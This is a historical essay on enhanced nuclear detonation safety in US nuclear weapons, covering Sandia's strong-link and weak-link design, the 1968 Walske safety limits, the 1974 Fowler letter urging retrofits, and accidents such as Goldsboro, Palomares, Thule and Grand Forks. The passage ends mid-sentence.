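# Institutional resistance to enhanced nuclear detonation safety in the US stockpile

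## What is enhanced nuclear detonation safety?

Enhanced nuclear detonation safety (ENDS) is a way of designing nuclear weapons so that a fire, a crash or a lightning strike cannot arm them. Engineers at Sandia, the US laboratory responsible for the non-nuclear parts of nuclear weapons, developed it between 1968 and 1972. In 1974 they asked the government to modify or retire the older bombs and missiles that US aircraft carried. The last weapon type they were worried about stayed on alert until 1990.

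A nuclear weapon must always work when the proper authority orders its use and must never detonate otherwise. Weaver, in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, calls this the "Always/Never" problem. The two demands conflict in practice because any switch that engineers add to prevent unintended detonation is one more part that can fail and make the weapon a dud. The Army raised this objection in the late 1950s, when Sandia wanted to put an extra switch in ballistic missile warheads.

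### The organisations

Sandia began in September 1945 as Z Division, the ordnance-engineering arm of the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico (Furman, *Sandia National Laboratories*, 1988). Its work came to cover all the non-nuclear elements of all US nuclear weapons (Sandia National Laboratories, *Nuclear Weapons*, 2015). Two physics laboratories, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore in California, design the nuclear explosive. A civilian agency has overseen all three laboratories: the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) until 1975, the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) until 1977, and the Department of Energy (DOE) since then. The Army, Navy and Air Force say what they need from a weapon, then keep and operate it. During the Cold War, the Defense Department dealt with the civilian agency through the Military Liaison Committee (MLC).

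Both sides were supposed to judge whether a weapon was safe. Spray's *History of US nuclear weapon safety assessment* traces that principle to the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It was less clear which side could overrule the other in practice.

### Detonation and dispersal

In the early bombs, crews kept the nuclear material apart from the rest of the weapon until shortly before use, so a crash was very unlikely to cause a nuclear explosion. From the late 1950s the laboratories moved to "sealed-pit" weapons, with plutonium permanently inside a shell of high explosive. Donnell (2011) explains in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* that these weapons needed much less maintenance and suited forces that had to be ready at short notice. But safety now depended on switches that kept electrical energy away from the detonators.

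A sealed-pit weapon can have two kinds of accident. In an accidental nuclear detonation, the explosive goes off as designed, compresses the plutonium and produces a nuclear yield. In plutonium dispersal, the explosive burns or detonates without a nuclear explosion and scatters the plutonium. A design property called one-point safety normally keeps the second kind of accident from becoming the first. It requires that if the explosive goes off at a single point, as it probably would in a crash, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than that of four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million. One-point safety does not prevent a nuclear detonation if the weapon's own arming and firing circuits set off the explosive as designed, which is the danger that enhanced nuclear detonation safety (ENDS) addresses.

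Plutonium dispersal is much less disastrous than a nuclear explosion, but still serious. *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), written for the House Armed Services Committee by a panel under the physicist Sidney Drell, estimates that if the chemical explosive in one typical warhead detonates, roughly 100 square kilometres downwind could need decontamination, at a cost of half a billion dollars or more. If the explosive burns without detonating, the area is about one square kilometre. The areas differ because a detonation turns much more of the plutonium into particles small enough to lodge in the lungs.

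ENDS does little about dispersal, since a fire can still reach the explosive. Insensitive high explosive (IHE) reduces that risk because it is very hard to set off by fire or impact. The House Armed Services Committee panel listed an impact speed of about 100 miles per hour as enough to detonate conventional high explosive, compared with 1,200 to 1,300 for IHE. But IHE holds only about two-thirds as much energy per pound, so a warhead that uses it must be heavier and larger for the same yield. ENDS adds no comparable weight or size, and the panel called it relatively simple and inexpensive. Objections to the weight of IHE therefore do not apply to ENDS, although the two often came up together in later disputes.

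### The Walske criteria

On 14 March 1968 Carl Walske, chairman of the Military Liaison Committee (MLC), sent the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) a letter setting new limits on the probability of an accidental nuclear detonation. The discussions behind the letter had begun in 1967, before a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule, Greenland, in January 1968. Stevens (2001), who took part in Sandia's safety work, gives the fullest account of these discussions in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*.

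Walske's difficulty was with the existing wording. A typical requirement of the time set the probability of a premature detonation from random component failure at no more than one in a million during storage, transport and handling. It gave no unit: one in a million per weapon, per year, per accident, or for the whole stockpile? Suppose it meant per weapon. The United States had something like 10,000 weapons, and the risk to the country was then

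10,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/100.

No official could defend a one in 100 chance of an accidental nuclear explosion. Sandia's designers had in fact meant a one in a million chance for each accident involving one weapon. Weaver reports that some other agencies calculated the risk assuming an accident had already happened, while others included the likelihood of the accident. An earlier Defense Department study had calculated the risk per year. It proposed ceilings of one in 100,000 for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 for atomic bombs, on the theory that the public would tolerate nuclear accidents about as often as major natural disasters.

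Walske proposed separate limits for everyday conditions and for accidents. "Normal environments" are the storage and operating conditions that a weapon must survive in full working order. For these the limit became one in a billion per warhead over its lifetime. "Abnormal environments" are conditions such as fire, crash or lightning, in which the weapon must stay safe but need not still work. There the limit stayed at one in a million, now explicitly for each accident or exposure. The same sum for everyday conditions now gave

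10,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 1/100,000,

which Stevens describes as probably acceptable.

That second figure leaves out the risk from accidents, which depends on how many there are. Donnell counts 32 in the history of the US programme. If each had involved one weapon that only just met the limit, the combined chance of a nuclear detonation would have been about three in 100,000. Some accidents involved several weapons, which raises the total, but it remains small. This estimate assumes that the weapons met the limit, and in 1968 nobody had shown that they did.

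In the letter, according to Stevens, Walske was drafting standard paragraphs for the written requirements of future bombs and warheads, so it was debatable whether they applied to the thousands of weapons already in service. Walske also told the AEC, based on informal talks with laboratory staff, that the new limits would not add to development times or costs. Donnell quotes the same two limits from the DOE rules of four decades later.

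### Sandia's safety department

Concern about safety at Sandia predated the letter and had met resistance. Tom Brumleve, an engineer at the laboratory's California site, had argued for reform since at least 1965, when management withdrew a paper of his and told him to support it with specific cases. He rewrote it around one case. People at Sandia judged that the case still did not support his conclusions, and his department manager, Bob Peurifoy, declined to approve publication. The report went to selected reviewers instead. Peurifoy, who had already suggested switches that would respond only to a special signal, later became the most persistent advocate of upgrading old weapons.

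In February 1968 Jack Howard, the vice president for weapon development, called a management review of nuclear safety. Bill Stevens, later a historian, believes it was Sandia's first. A reorganisation on 1 July gave the subject its own department, with Stevens in charge. He remembers the arrangement as a kind of bet. The department would have about half a dozen technical staff and two years of funding, and it would close unless it found a new approach that improved safety by orders of magnitude. A division under Stan Spray was responsible for finding one.

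Ullrich's *Turning Point* (2017) dates the founding of an "independent safety organization" inside Sandia to 1968. The department did sit outside the line of managers who developed weapons, and some senior people called it the laboratory's conscience, or its police. Stevens rejects both descriptions. By his account, the engineers who designed each weapon remained responsible for its safety, as did their superiors, up to Sandia's president. Spray's division invented safety concepts, pressed project teams to adopt them and gave advice. It was not assigned to assess or certify designs, so presumably it could not reject them either.

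Stevens is describing his own department, often from memory. The National Security Archive (2022), which obtained the declassified history, considers it valuable but notes that a complete account would need more information from the AEC's headquarters, the Pentagon and the military commands. Stevens is probably as good a source as any on what he asked of his own staff.

### How the design works

The new department began by distrusting the kind of number Walske had just set. Military contractors were estimating the chance of an accidental detonation at about one in 100 billion, and no record of accidents could support such figures. Stevens's staff tried to find out whether the chance could be calculated even in principle. For an exercise named Project HOTPOINT, they designed the circuits of an imaginary electric stove, with switching roughly like that of an early nuclear weapon, to avoid using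 secret drawings. Preliminary runs on Sandia's fastest scientific computer produced far more possible failure paths than anyone could examine.

The group proposed that designers make safety depend only on a few parts whose behaviour in a fire followed from well-understood physical properties, because nobody could predict everything that a complicated weapon might do in a fire. Anyone who doubted the prediction for a part could test it by putting the part in a fire. The group had the basic scheme by mid-1969, published it within Sandia by the spring of 1970 and briefed the Defense Department later that year.

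Enhanced nuclear detonation safety starts with a barrier around the parts needed for detonation. The barrier keeps out electrical energy from elsewhere in the weapon, from the aircraft or from lightning. The space inside is called the exclusion region. As long as the barrier holds, what happens in the wiring outside matters little.

A perfect barrier would make the weapon useless, so the barrier must have openings for the energy that arms and fires the weapon. At each opening, a switch called a strong link blocks energy from the exclusion region until it receives a signal that an accident is very unlikely to produce. Many older arming switches responded to ordinary electrical power from the aircraft, which a damaged cable can supply by chance. An ENDS weapon instead needs a particular complex pattern, the unique signal, which shows that a person intends to arm it. Weaver adds that the weapon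 does not hold this pattern until the crew deliberately sends it, so a fault inside the weapon cannot release it. A second strong link responds to the motion of the intended flight.

No barrier survives every fire, and a strong link that has melted cannot be relied on to prevent detonation. The design therefore includes a weak link, a part essential to detonation that fails permanently in an accident before the strong links can fail. As the temperature rises, the weapon becomes inoperable before it loses their protection. Designers do not need to know how hot the fire will get or how long it will burn, as long as the parts fail in that order.

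How does this get to one in a million? According to the House Armed Services Committee panel, analysis and tests over a very broad range of accidents give confidence that a single strong link will fail to isolate the warhead less than once in a thousand times. With two independent strong links the chance that both fail is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000,

which is the Walske limit for accidents. Engineers can hope to demonstrate one in a thousand for a single device. They cannot do the same for one in a million by destroying complete weapons, because the tests would be ruinously expensive and, as Donnell points out, no number of them would cover all the accidents that might occur.

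That multiplication is valid only if the two strong links fail independently. Suppose that one accident in 10,000 involved some condition that defeated both together. The chance of failure could then be no better than one in 10,000, a hundred times the limit, however good each device was. Extreme heat is the most obvious shared cause, and the weak link is there to deal with it. Others are harder to rule out. The House Armed Services Committee panel, which wanted ENDS in every weapon, conceded that nobody can confirm a figure like one in a million for all contingencies. The figure is inferred from the design more than measured, but it depends on the behaviour of a few parts that people can test, and the older designs had nothing equivalent.

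By early 1972 Sandia's tests had also shown that ordinary circuit boards could conduct electricity in unplanned ways once they had charred, which greatly strengthened the argument for relying on specially designed parts. Work on preventing plutonium dispersal had gone more slowly. From 1968 to 1970, in Project CRESCENT, Sandia and Los Alamos had studied an accident-resistant bomb that would protect the explosive with a very strong case and thermal insulation. The case would have made the bomb several inches wider and correspondingly heavier, which the Air Force was unlikely to want. A joint group from the two laboratories then compared seven other approaches, and in April 1972 it recommended IHE for a proposed new high-yield bomb. The explosive it had in mind was still early in development. ENDS was ready for designers to use, but every weapon then in the stockpile had been built without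 it.

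## What did Sandia's engineers ask for in 1974?

In September 1973 Sandia promoted Bob Peurifoy to director of weapon development. As a manager some years earlier, he had declined to approve Tom Brumleve's safety paper. Peurifoy spent 39 years designing and developing nuclear weapons, according to the watchdog group Nuclear Watch New Mexico. Before this promotion he had not had access to many of the accident reports. He then read all the known ones, and later recalled that they had scared him. He made ENDS compulsory in every new weapon design.

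That did not make the bombs and missiles already in service any safer. By the end of the year, Stevens writes, Peurifoy had reviewed the stockpile in light of Sandia's recent work on accidents and concluded that the weapons carried by aircraft were a high safety risk. Many of them were on quick reaction alert, meaning they were loaded on aircraft that waited on the ground, ready to take off within minutes. Unlike weapons in storage bunkers, they sat close to jet fuel and live electrical circuits.

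Peurifoy proposed a retrofit that would add ENDS to four types of bomb already in service: the B28FI, B43, B57 and B61-1. (The endings FI and -1 mark versions.) His superior, Sandia vice president Glenn Fowler, agreed and arranged a hearing before Small Staff, the laboratory's top management council.

### Two briefings

W. Ray Reynolds gave the briefing on 1 February 1974. Reactions ranged from indifference to open opposition. Two other vice presidents led the opposition: Tom Cook, who ran Sandia's California laboratory, and Al Narath, who ran research. They argued that recommending a retrofit would suggest that Sandia's work had been imperfect, that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones anyway, and that a retrofit would use up resources that could go to more challenging research. Their arguments prevailed, although none of them, as Stevens reports them, contradicted the test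 results.

Jack Howard, by then executive vice president, apparently took no side. Stevens would have expected him to support a safety proposal because Howard had called the 1968 safety review. Stevens's only explanation is that Howard had not been involved in developing this one. Stevens heard about the meeting from others, so the details may be less reliable than the outcome.

In April, Fowler and Peurifoy took the proposal to Washington and briefed Army Major General Ernest Graves, who headed the AEC's Division of Military Application. Stevens places Graves at ERDA, which did not exist until 1975. The proposal had grown since February to include IHE as well as ENDS. Graves and his staff heard the proposal but did not act on it.

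Fowler and Peurifoy had some reason to expect more, because much the same argument had worked two years earlier. In May 1972 an Army safety committee found unanimously that the design of Safeguard, an antimissile system then under development, would not meet the Defense Department's safety standard. Don Lewis, Sandia's adviser to the committee, had told it that nobody could predict how the Army's circuits would behave in an accident. The Army appealed to Carl Walske, who had set the 1968 limits. Stevens remembers Walske asking whether anyone could support even the Army's own, looser figure for the risk. When nobody else spoke, Stevens told him that the hardware would be unpredictable in an accident. Walske ordered a special assessment, which found a single fault that could have fired the launch circuits of one of the missiles. The designers corrected it.

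Safeguard, however, was not yet in service. Peurifoy wanted to change weapons that the military already had on its aircraft.

### The Fowler letter

Fowler put the case to Graves in a secret letter on 15 November 1974. Charlie Burks, who managed the department responsible for the B61 bomb, drafted the letter. A copy is among the programme documents in Sandia National Laboratories' *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb* (1985).

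Fowler began by explaining how the problem had arisen. Engineers had designed most of the air-delivered weapons assuming they would spend nearly all their time in storage bunkers, with a few short journeys. In the early 1960s the military started keeping large numbers of them on alert, on the ground and in the air. The written requirements for new weapons began to describe accidents realistically only in 1968. By this account, the weapons fell short because their use had changed after Sandia designed them. This partly addresses the worry about Sandia's reputation, although there is no evidence that Fowler framed it this way for Cook and Narath's benefit.

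He then tabulated the safety requirements in force when each weapon entered the stockpile. For some types the only accident condition was fire, and for others it was fire and shock. The longest list also included the crash of an F-4 fighter, flying fragments, nuclear radiation, lightning and flooding. According to a note to the table, one requirement applied only if no electrical signals reached the weapon except the normal ones for monitoring and control. A designer could meet that requirement without considering what would happen if damaged wiring sent power into the bomb.

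Graves had already accepted that this was a gap. On 12 September he had written to Fowler suggesting that future requirements should oblige designers to keep weapons safe even when faulty signals reached them. The general had attended the April briefing without acting on it, but he agreed with Sandia's principle for future weapons, and Fowler's letter applied it to existing ones.

The table below lists Fowler's recommendations with the dates he gave. The two date columns apparently show when development and production for the stockpile began.

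| Weapon | What it was | Development | Stockpile | Fowler's recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W25 | Warhead of the Genie air-to-air rocket | Nov 1954 | Jan 1957 | Retire or retrofit |
| W28 | Warhead of the Hound Dog missile | Aug 1954 | Aug 1958 | Retire or retrofit |
| B28 EX and RE | Bomb | Aug 1954 | Aug 1958 | Replace with newer B61s and the B77 |
| B28FI | Bomb | Sept 1960 | July 1962 | Replace with the B77 |
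| B43 | Bomb | Oct 1956 | Feb 1960 | Replace with newer B61s and the B77 |
| B53 | Bomb | Dec 1958 | Aug 1962 | Retire or retrofit |
| B57 | Bomb with antisubmarine and tactical versions | Jan 1960 | Jan 1963 | Antisubmarine: retire or retrofit. Tactical: replace with a new bomb |
| B61-0, 1 and 2 | Bomb | Jan 1963 | Jan 1968 | Retire or retrofit |
| W69 | Warhead of the SRAM short-range missile | Jan 1967 | Feb 1972 | Retire or retrofit |
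| W72 | Warhead of the Walleye guided bomb | May 1969 | Sept 1970 | Retire or retrofit |

Fowler listed seven weapon types to retire or retrofit and four to replace. The B57 was on both lists, which together covered every weapon in his table. Peurifoy had asked for changes to four bombs in February, and by November Sandia was telling the AEC that no air-delivered weapon in the stockpile met current standards for accidents.

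Some of the weapons were nearly new. The W69 had entered the stockpile almost four years after Walske's letter, though its development had started the year before the letter. The B61-2 was just arriving. Waiting for obsolete weapons to retire, as Small Staff had preferred, would therefore leave these newer ones in service for a long time.

Fowler wanted the seven types on the first list either retired or fitted with two independent safety devices based on strong and weak links. He did not include IHE, although it had been part of the April briefing. Leaving it out made the retrofit easier to carry out. The second list depended on the B77, a new bomb, and on the B61-3 and B61-4, all of which were still in development. Fowler offered the whole programme as work for "the next decade", so even if it had been accepted in full, some of the old bombs would have remained on aircraft into the 1980s.

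Fowler wrote that the new bombs would meet the new requirements as long as a feature that could override the unique signal stayed switched off. He did not explain why a crew would want it on. Presumably it was meant for aircraft that lacked the equipment to send the signal.

### Why Fowler did not call the weapons unsafe

Fowler's central claim was that existing safing devices, which prevent a weapon from arming, could not be relied on to keep it in a "predictably safe state" during an accident. He said that charred plastic or melted solder might carry current around a safing device, or stray voltage might operate the device itself.

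Sandia's tests had shown the first of these. Fowler's evidence for the second came from ordinary service. Many of the bombs had a Ready/Safe switch, which the crew moved with direct current from the aircraft. An attachment to the letter summarised faults in this equipment between 1961 and 1974, including cases where the switch had moved unintentionally. Burks later spoke of more than thirty such incidents. They had not come close to detonating a bomb, because arming requires further steps, but they showed that a device on which safety depended could change position by accident.

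Sandia had started reviewing the existing stockpile for accident safety in 1970, before Peurifoy's promotion, and had stepped up the work in late 1973. Fowler called the results interim and wrote that aircraft weapons came first because of these switch incidents and the history of aircraft accidents.

None of this gave a probability of detonation. To call the B28 unsafe in Walske's terms, Fowler would have had to show that its chance of detonating in an accident exceeded one in a million. Sandia could not calculate that chance for the older designs, so it could not show whether they were above or below the limit. But because the limit was a requirement, in Sandia's view failing to show that a weapon met it was reason enough to act.

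The accident record could not settle the matter. By 1974 the United States had had about thirty serious accidents with nuclear weapons and no accidental nuclear detonation. Suppose that each accident had exposed one weapon, and that the true chance of detonation was one in 100, which is 10,000 times the limit. The chance of getting through thirty accidents without a detonation would still have been

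(99/100)³⁰ ≈ 0.74.

If the chance of a detonation in each accident had been about one in a hundred, thirty accidents would still have passed without one about three times out of four. At one in ten, that would have happened only about 4 per cent of the time, so the clean record is evidence against very high risks. But it gives little indication of where the risk lay between one in ten and one in a million.

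Fowler's wording was therefore accurate, and hard to refute without new evidence that the old devices were predictable. But it was also easy to delay acting on, because officials told that safety could not be assured could reply that nobody had shown how large the danger was. The Defense Department later made roughly that argument.

### Did Fowler ask for limits on alert?

According to Stevens, Sandia also made a more urgent request in the letter. Until the weapons were fixed or gone, he writes, Sandia recommended telling the Secretary of Defense about the risks of keeping them on quick reaction alert. It also wanted the AEC to recommend restricting alert to missions "absolutely required for national security reasons".

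The copy that Sandia National Laboratories reprinted has no such passage. After the two lists, Fowler recalls Graves telling him earlier that month that replacing aircraft weapons for safety was part of a larger plan to modernise the stockpile. In an almost mild tone, Fowler says he hopes the urgency of the safety question will advance that plan, and he offers Sandia's help.

The reprint seems to be incomplete, though. Fowler introduces a description of how each weapon was kept safe, with Sandia's verdict on it, but those descriptions are missing. A passage about alert could have been lost with them. Stevens is also a good witness. His name is on the 1974 distribution list, and he puts the key phrase in quotation marks, so he probably had a text in front of him. More likely than not, the request was real, but Stevens is the only source for it so far.

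The distinction matters because the two requests would have been received very differently. A ten-year programme of retrofits and replacements would have cost money but could have been fitted into existing plans. A recommendation to take weapons off alert would have concerned the Air Force's current operations and presented the Secretary of Defense with a contractor's judgement of risk.

### What the letter changed

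Graves had heard a briefing in April, which he could treat as one more proposal from a laboratory with new technology to offer. The letter he received in November was signed, named the weapons, and explained what was wrong with them. Sandia made twelve numbered copies in the main series, which went to Graves, the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore and a colleague of each, four officials at the AEC's Albuquerque office, Cook, Sandia's president Morgan Sparks, and Fowler himself. If one of the listed bombs had detonated in a fire the following year, an investigator could have found out who had known about the problem and since when.

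Peurifoy later wrote that the letter caused an uproar in Washington because it had destroyed "plausible deniability". The AEC had to judge safety for itself, and its own laboratory had now formally said that it could not vouch for a large part of the stockpile. The AEC could accept the finding and press the military to act, reject it and give reasons, or ask for more study, which is mostly what happened.

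Nobody at the Defense Department was on the list of twelve. The department learned of the letter anyway, and some people there called it "the Halloween letter" because of the shock it was said to have given Don Cotter. Cotter was the assistant to the Secretary of Defense for atomic energy and, since the autumn of 1973, chairman of the MLC, the post from which Walske had issued the 1968 limits. Some later accounts call him an AEC official, perhaps because he had once been a Sandia engineer, but in 1974 he spoke for the military side. He reportedly answered that the stockpile belonged to the Defense Department, that the department considered it safe, and that Sandia's engineers should remember who they were.

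Cotter and Graves later visited Sandia, where Stan Spray showed them weapon parts that had been burned and crushed in tests and real accidents. This became known as the Burned Board briefing, after a charred circuit board. According to Stevens, the two men reportedly reacted so angrily that their comments "defied reason". Stevens does not say what the comments were, and he was hardly neutral, since his own department had produced the exhibit.

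The response went beyond anger. Cotter's executive secretary, Colonel Dick Brodie, soon took steps to make IHE mandatory for the B77. An unsigned paper of 24 April 1975, reprinted with the letter and evidently written from the Defense Department's side, argued for modernising the stockpile partly on safety grounds. Its author treated the complaint that some weapons fell short of current safety standards as criticism from outside the department, but took the consequences seriously. The accidents at Palomares, in Spain, and Thule had already ended bomber flights on airborne alert. The author warned that an accident with a nuclear yield could bring restrictions that greatly weakened the deterrent, an argument for safer bombs that a commander who cared only about readiness could accept.

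Fowler took a real risk. The laboratory's management had turned down the retrofit in February, and he then told its sponsor in writing that weapons held by its main customer were inadequate. According to Stevens, the official reason that Fowler signed and Sparks did not was that all the weapons concerned had come from the programmes Fowler oversaw. By calling this the official story, Stevens hints at another, which he leaves out. Fowler kept his job, but Peurifoy, who admired him for writing the letter, said that Sandia, the AEC and the Defense Department had all abused him for it.

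The main formal reply came on 6 May 1975, when the MLC approved a joint study of the safety of the entire stockpile.

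## How dangerous were the older weapons?

The joint study apparently gave no figure for the risk, and nobody has produced a good one since. *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (National Security Archive, 2014) summarises a classified 1987 review by Dick Brodie, who had been Cotter's executive secretary and later worked at Sandia. According to Brodie, a formal review in the mid-1970s, presumably the joint study, found that nobody could predict, for any weapon in the stockpile, at what point certain accident conditions would cause a nuclear detonation. Analysts could not even show "how 'unsafe' a weapon was".

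Earlier estimates varied widely. In 1958 an officer told President Eisenhower that the chance of a sealed-pit weapon going off by accident approached zero. The following year Carl Carlson, a young physicist at Sandia, put the chance of spontaneous detonation, excluding human error, at one in 100 million. A military risk study that Weaver cites gave one in 10 million over the lifetime of a weapon in storage. For weapons loaded on aircraft, the same study put the chance of an accidental hydrogen bomb explosion at one in five every decade, and rated an atomic bomb explosion as certain. The last estimate was too high, since no atomic bomb ever went off by accident. The rest are hard to check, so the case against the older weapons depends mostly on laboratory tests and a few accidents.

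### What Spray's group found

Stan Spray's group at Sandia burned, baked and crushed weapon parts to see how they would fail. Designers had generally assumed that the parts would fail safely. Donnell gives two of these assumptions, neither of which had a technical basis: heat would separate soldered joints and break the circuit, and a short circuit to ground would turn the weapon into a dud.

Fire or impact could defeat the electrical safeguards in older weapons. Circuit boards were made of fibreglass, which insulates, but a charred board could conduct current between points that the designer had kept apart. Some weapons had heat-sensitive fuses, whose solder was supposed to melt in a fire and cut off the current. Eric Schlosser reports in *Command and Control* (2013), a history of nuclear weapon accidents, that the molten solder could flow back into place and reconnect the wires. Some short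 circuits to ground caused further faults instead of disabling the weapon. Weaver adds that wires from opposite sides of a crushed warhead could touch, and that a blow or a stray signal could force a switch closed.

Spray's results showed that the old argument for safety was wrong, because safety devices could fail in the dangerous direction. They did not show how often this would happen or how likely it was to lead to a nuclear detonation. A detonation also requires a source of power, a path from it to the firing circuits, and firing circuits that still work when the current arrives. A fire that chars the boards may ruin the battery first, or it may set off the explosive at one point and disperse plutonium without a nuclear detonation.

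A wiring fault could also defeat a safety device without any fire. In 1962, at an overseas base, airmen unloaded four B28FI bombs that had been on quick reaction alert and found the ready/safe switches in the armed position. Stevens, whose division investigated, says Paul Souder took seven months to find the cause. A loose nut in a junction box on the aircraft had connected an obsolete heating circuit to an arming line, bypassing the control the crew would have used. A detonation would still have required other steps, and the Defense Department did not class the event as an accident. But the B28FI was still in service twelve years later, when Peurifoy proposed his retrofit.

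### Goldsboro, 1961

On 24 January 1961 the right wing of a B-52 on airborne alert failed near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and the aircraft broke up. Five of the eight crew survived. Its two Mk 39 hydrogen bombs, each with a yield of about four megatons, fell separately. Sandia's *Accident Report of B52G Near Seymour Johnson Air Force Base* (1961) records that neither detonated.

As the aircraft broke up, lanyards pulled the safing pins out of one bomb. Its generator started, its parachute opened, and it went through most of the arming sequence for a real attack before landing almost intact. According to reports the National Security Archive published in 2022, the bomb did not detonate because its arm/safe switch was still set to "safe". Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer who reviewed the accident in 1969, counted four safety mechanisms, three of which had failed. He described the fourth as "one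 simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch".

The three events Jones counts separately were closer to a single piece of bad luck. Several of the devices were there to detect that the bomb had left the aircraft and was falling, and both were true in this accident. As Donnell points out, a bomb's devices detect much the same thing in an accidental drop as in a deliberate one. The Mk 39 effectively had one barrier against this kind of accident, however many devices its designers had installed.

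The other bomb's parachute did not open, so the timer never started the high-voltage battery. The bomb broke apart when it hit the ground, and the impact turned the indicator on its arm/safe switch to "armed" but also wrecked the switch's contacts. The National Security Archive at first thought this bomb had come closer to detonating than the first, but corrected itself within days, after hearing from Schlosser. The bomb could not have fired, but it showed that a hard enough blow could move the kind of switch that had saved the first bomb.

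The danger at Goldsboro was a nuclear detonation, and the conventional explosive did not go off in either bomb. It is less clear how much the accident shows about the stockpile of 1974. Sandia had already designed a modification for the Mk 39, and after the crash the Air Force kept the remaining bombs in storage until they were modified. The Mk 39 is not in Fowler's table, but many of the bombs listed there still relied on a Ready/Safe switch, and Jones knew of several weapons that had flown with the switch in the wrong position.

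### Palomares and Thule

Five years later, on 17 January 1966, a B-52 collided with its refuelling tanker above Palomares, in southern Spain. Seven airmen died, and the bomber's four B28FI bombs fell. Searchers found one on land and recovered another from the Mediterranean eleven weeks later. The explosive in the other two went off on impact and scattered plutonium. (Weaver's figure of two is more likely right than the three in the National Security Archive's 2014 account, because Weaver accounts for all four bombs.) The United States shipped away about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation.

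On 21 January 1968 a fire broke out aboard another B-52 near Thule, Greenland. One crew member died, and the aircraft crashed on the sea ice about seven miles from the runway, carrying four more B28FIs. Weaver attributes the destruction of the bombs to fire, but according to other accounts the explosive in all four detonated. Clean-up crews removed about 6,700 cubic metres of contaminated ice, snow and water.

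At both places, the damage was plutonium dispersal. The bombs contained conventional explosive, and nothing in them kept a hard impact from setting it off. One-point safety did work. If the usual count is right, the explosive went off in six bombs, and none produced a nuclear yield. The arming and firing circuits didn't cause a detonation either, but the outcome alone doesn't show why. The safing devices may have held, or the bombs may have broken up before a stray current could have any effect. Peurifoy later wrote that the danger of a nuclear detonation was similar at Palomares and Goldsboro.

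An accidental nuclear explosion at Thule might have been mistaken for an attack. Strategic Air Command, which ran the US bomber force, kept a B-52 over the early warning radar there so that if the station went silent, the crew could report whether it had been attacked. An accidental explosion could have destroyed the radar and perhaps the aircraft. Fred Iklé, a former senior Pentagon official, believed it would have brought the country very close to accidental nuclear war.

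Ending airborne alert after Thule probably reduced the risk more than any change to a weapon in those years, but bombers on ground alert remained loaded and fuelled.

### Two accidents in September 1980

On the evening of 15 September 1980, a B-52 on alert at Grand Forks, North Dakota, was starting its engines when one caught fire. Maintenance staff had incorrectly reassembled a fuel strainer, and fuel from a full wing tank kept the fire burning for about three hours. Prairie Public's *January 27* (2023) describes paint bubbling and peeling on the bomb bay while firefighters hosed it down. A strong wind kept most of the fire away from the weapons.

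Accounts differ on what those weapons were. The War Zone's *The Time When A Burning B-52 Nearly Caused A Nuclear Catastrophe* lists eight SRAM missiles and four B28 bombs, which it describes as a standard load. Prairie Public also lists eight missiles and four hydrogen bombs. Other writers mention twelve missiles, probably because someone added the two numbers together. The Seattle Times' *Nearly A Nuclear Disaster* (1991) could say only that the weapon of concern was "almost certainly" the SRAM-A, because Air Force officials would not discuss the details. Eight missiles and four bombs is the most plausible load, although neither outlet that reports it cites an official document.

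The two types raised different worries. Roger Batzel, the director of the Livermore laboratory, testified about the missiles in 1988 at a closed hearing of the Senate Appropriations Subcommittee on Defense, which later released an edited transcript. He said that if the wind had blown the other way, the fire would have set off the conventional explosive in the warheads. He did not expect a nuclear explosion, but he expected plutonium to spread over about 60 square miles of North Dakota and Minnesota, with some 75,000 people living within 20 miles of the base. Senator Dennis DeConcini asked whether he knew this from testing, and Batzel said that he did.

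Batzel said in this testimony that the result could have been "probably worse than Chernobyl". He qualified this with "in one respect", which later accounts tend to omit. He was presumably not comparing areas, since his estimate was sixty square miles (about 155 square kilometres) and the Soviet authorities cleared everything within 30 kilometres of Chernobyl, an area of roughly 2,800 square kilometres. He more likely meant the plutonium, because he went on to discuss its presence in the soil and the need to clean it up. His estimate of the area is believable beside the 100 square kilometres that the House Armed Services Committee panel gave for a single warhead.

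The B28s might have produced a nuclear detonation. Stephen Schwartz, a specialist in US nuclear weapons quoted by The War Zone, says that two wires in the B28 ran too close to its casing, so prolonged heat could have caused a short circuit that armed and fired the bomb. He made the claim on Twitter, and the article gives no test results for it. The claim is consistent with Brodie's review, which lists the B28 among four weapons that Sandia wanted dealt with urgently because they might detonate. The others were the B53 bomb and the warheads of the Genie and Nike-Hercules air-defence missiles. Nobody has published an estimate of how often a burning B28 would have detonated.

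The weapons' own protection was not tested much at Grand Forks. Air Force officials told The Seattle Times that crews would have taken more drastic measures if the wind had been different, but it is hard to know how much those would have achieved. In January 1983 another B-52 at the same base, with no nuclear weapons aboard, burned out completely, killing five maintenance workers.

The second accident of that week began on 18 September, at a Titan II missile silo near Damascus, Arkansas. A repairman dropped a wrench socket, which fell about 70 feet, bounced and pierced a fuel tank. About eight and a half hours later, fuel vapour exploded, killing one serviceman, injuring 21 people and throwing the missile's nine-megaton warhead out of the silo. Recovery teams found the warhead intact, with no contamination.

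The missile and the maintenance routine failed, but the warhead neither detonated nor dispersed plutonium. This is probably the best single piece of evidence in defense of the older designs, though it involves only one warhead in one explosion, and a bomb that burns for hours beside a live aircraft circuit faces different stresses.

The Defense Department's official list of 32 accidents includes Damascus but apparently not Grand Forks. Schlosser said in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (2023) that a lot depends on the definition of an accident, and that many close calls never made the list.

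### What 23 fires can prove

The clean accident record left a wide range of possible risks open, and the fires on their own narrow it no further. Schlosser reports that by about 1968 accidents had put 23 weapons directly into fires, and none had detonated. Suppose that every such fire carried the same chance *p* of a nuclear detonation, and that the outcomes were independent. The chance of 23 fires without a detonation is then (1 − *p*)²³. The usual 95 per cent upper limit is the value of *p* at which so clean a record would turn up only 5 per cent of the time:

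(1 − *p*)²³ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/23) ≈ 0.12.

The record therefore rules out, at that level of confidence, a risk above about 12 per cent per fire. To support the Walske limit of one in a million in the same way, the number of fires without a detonation would have to be

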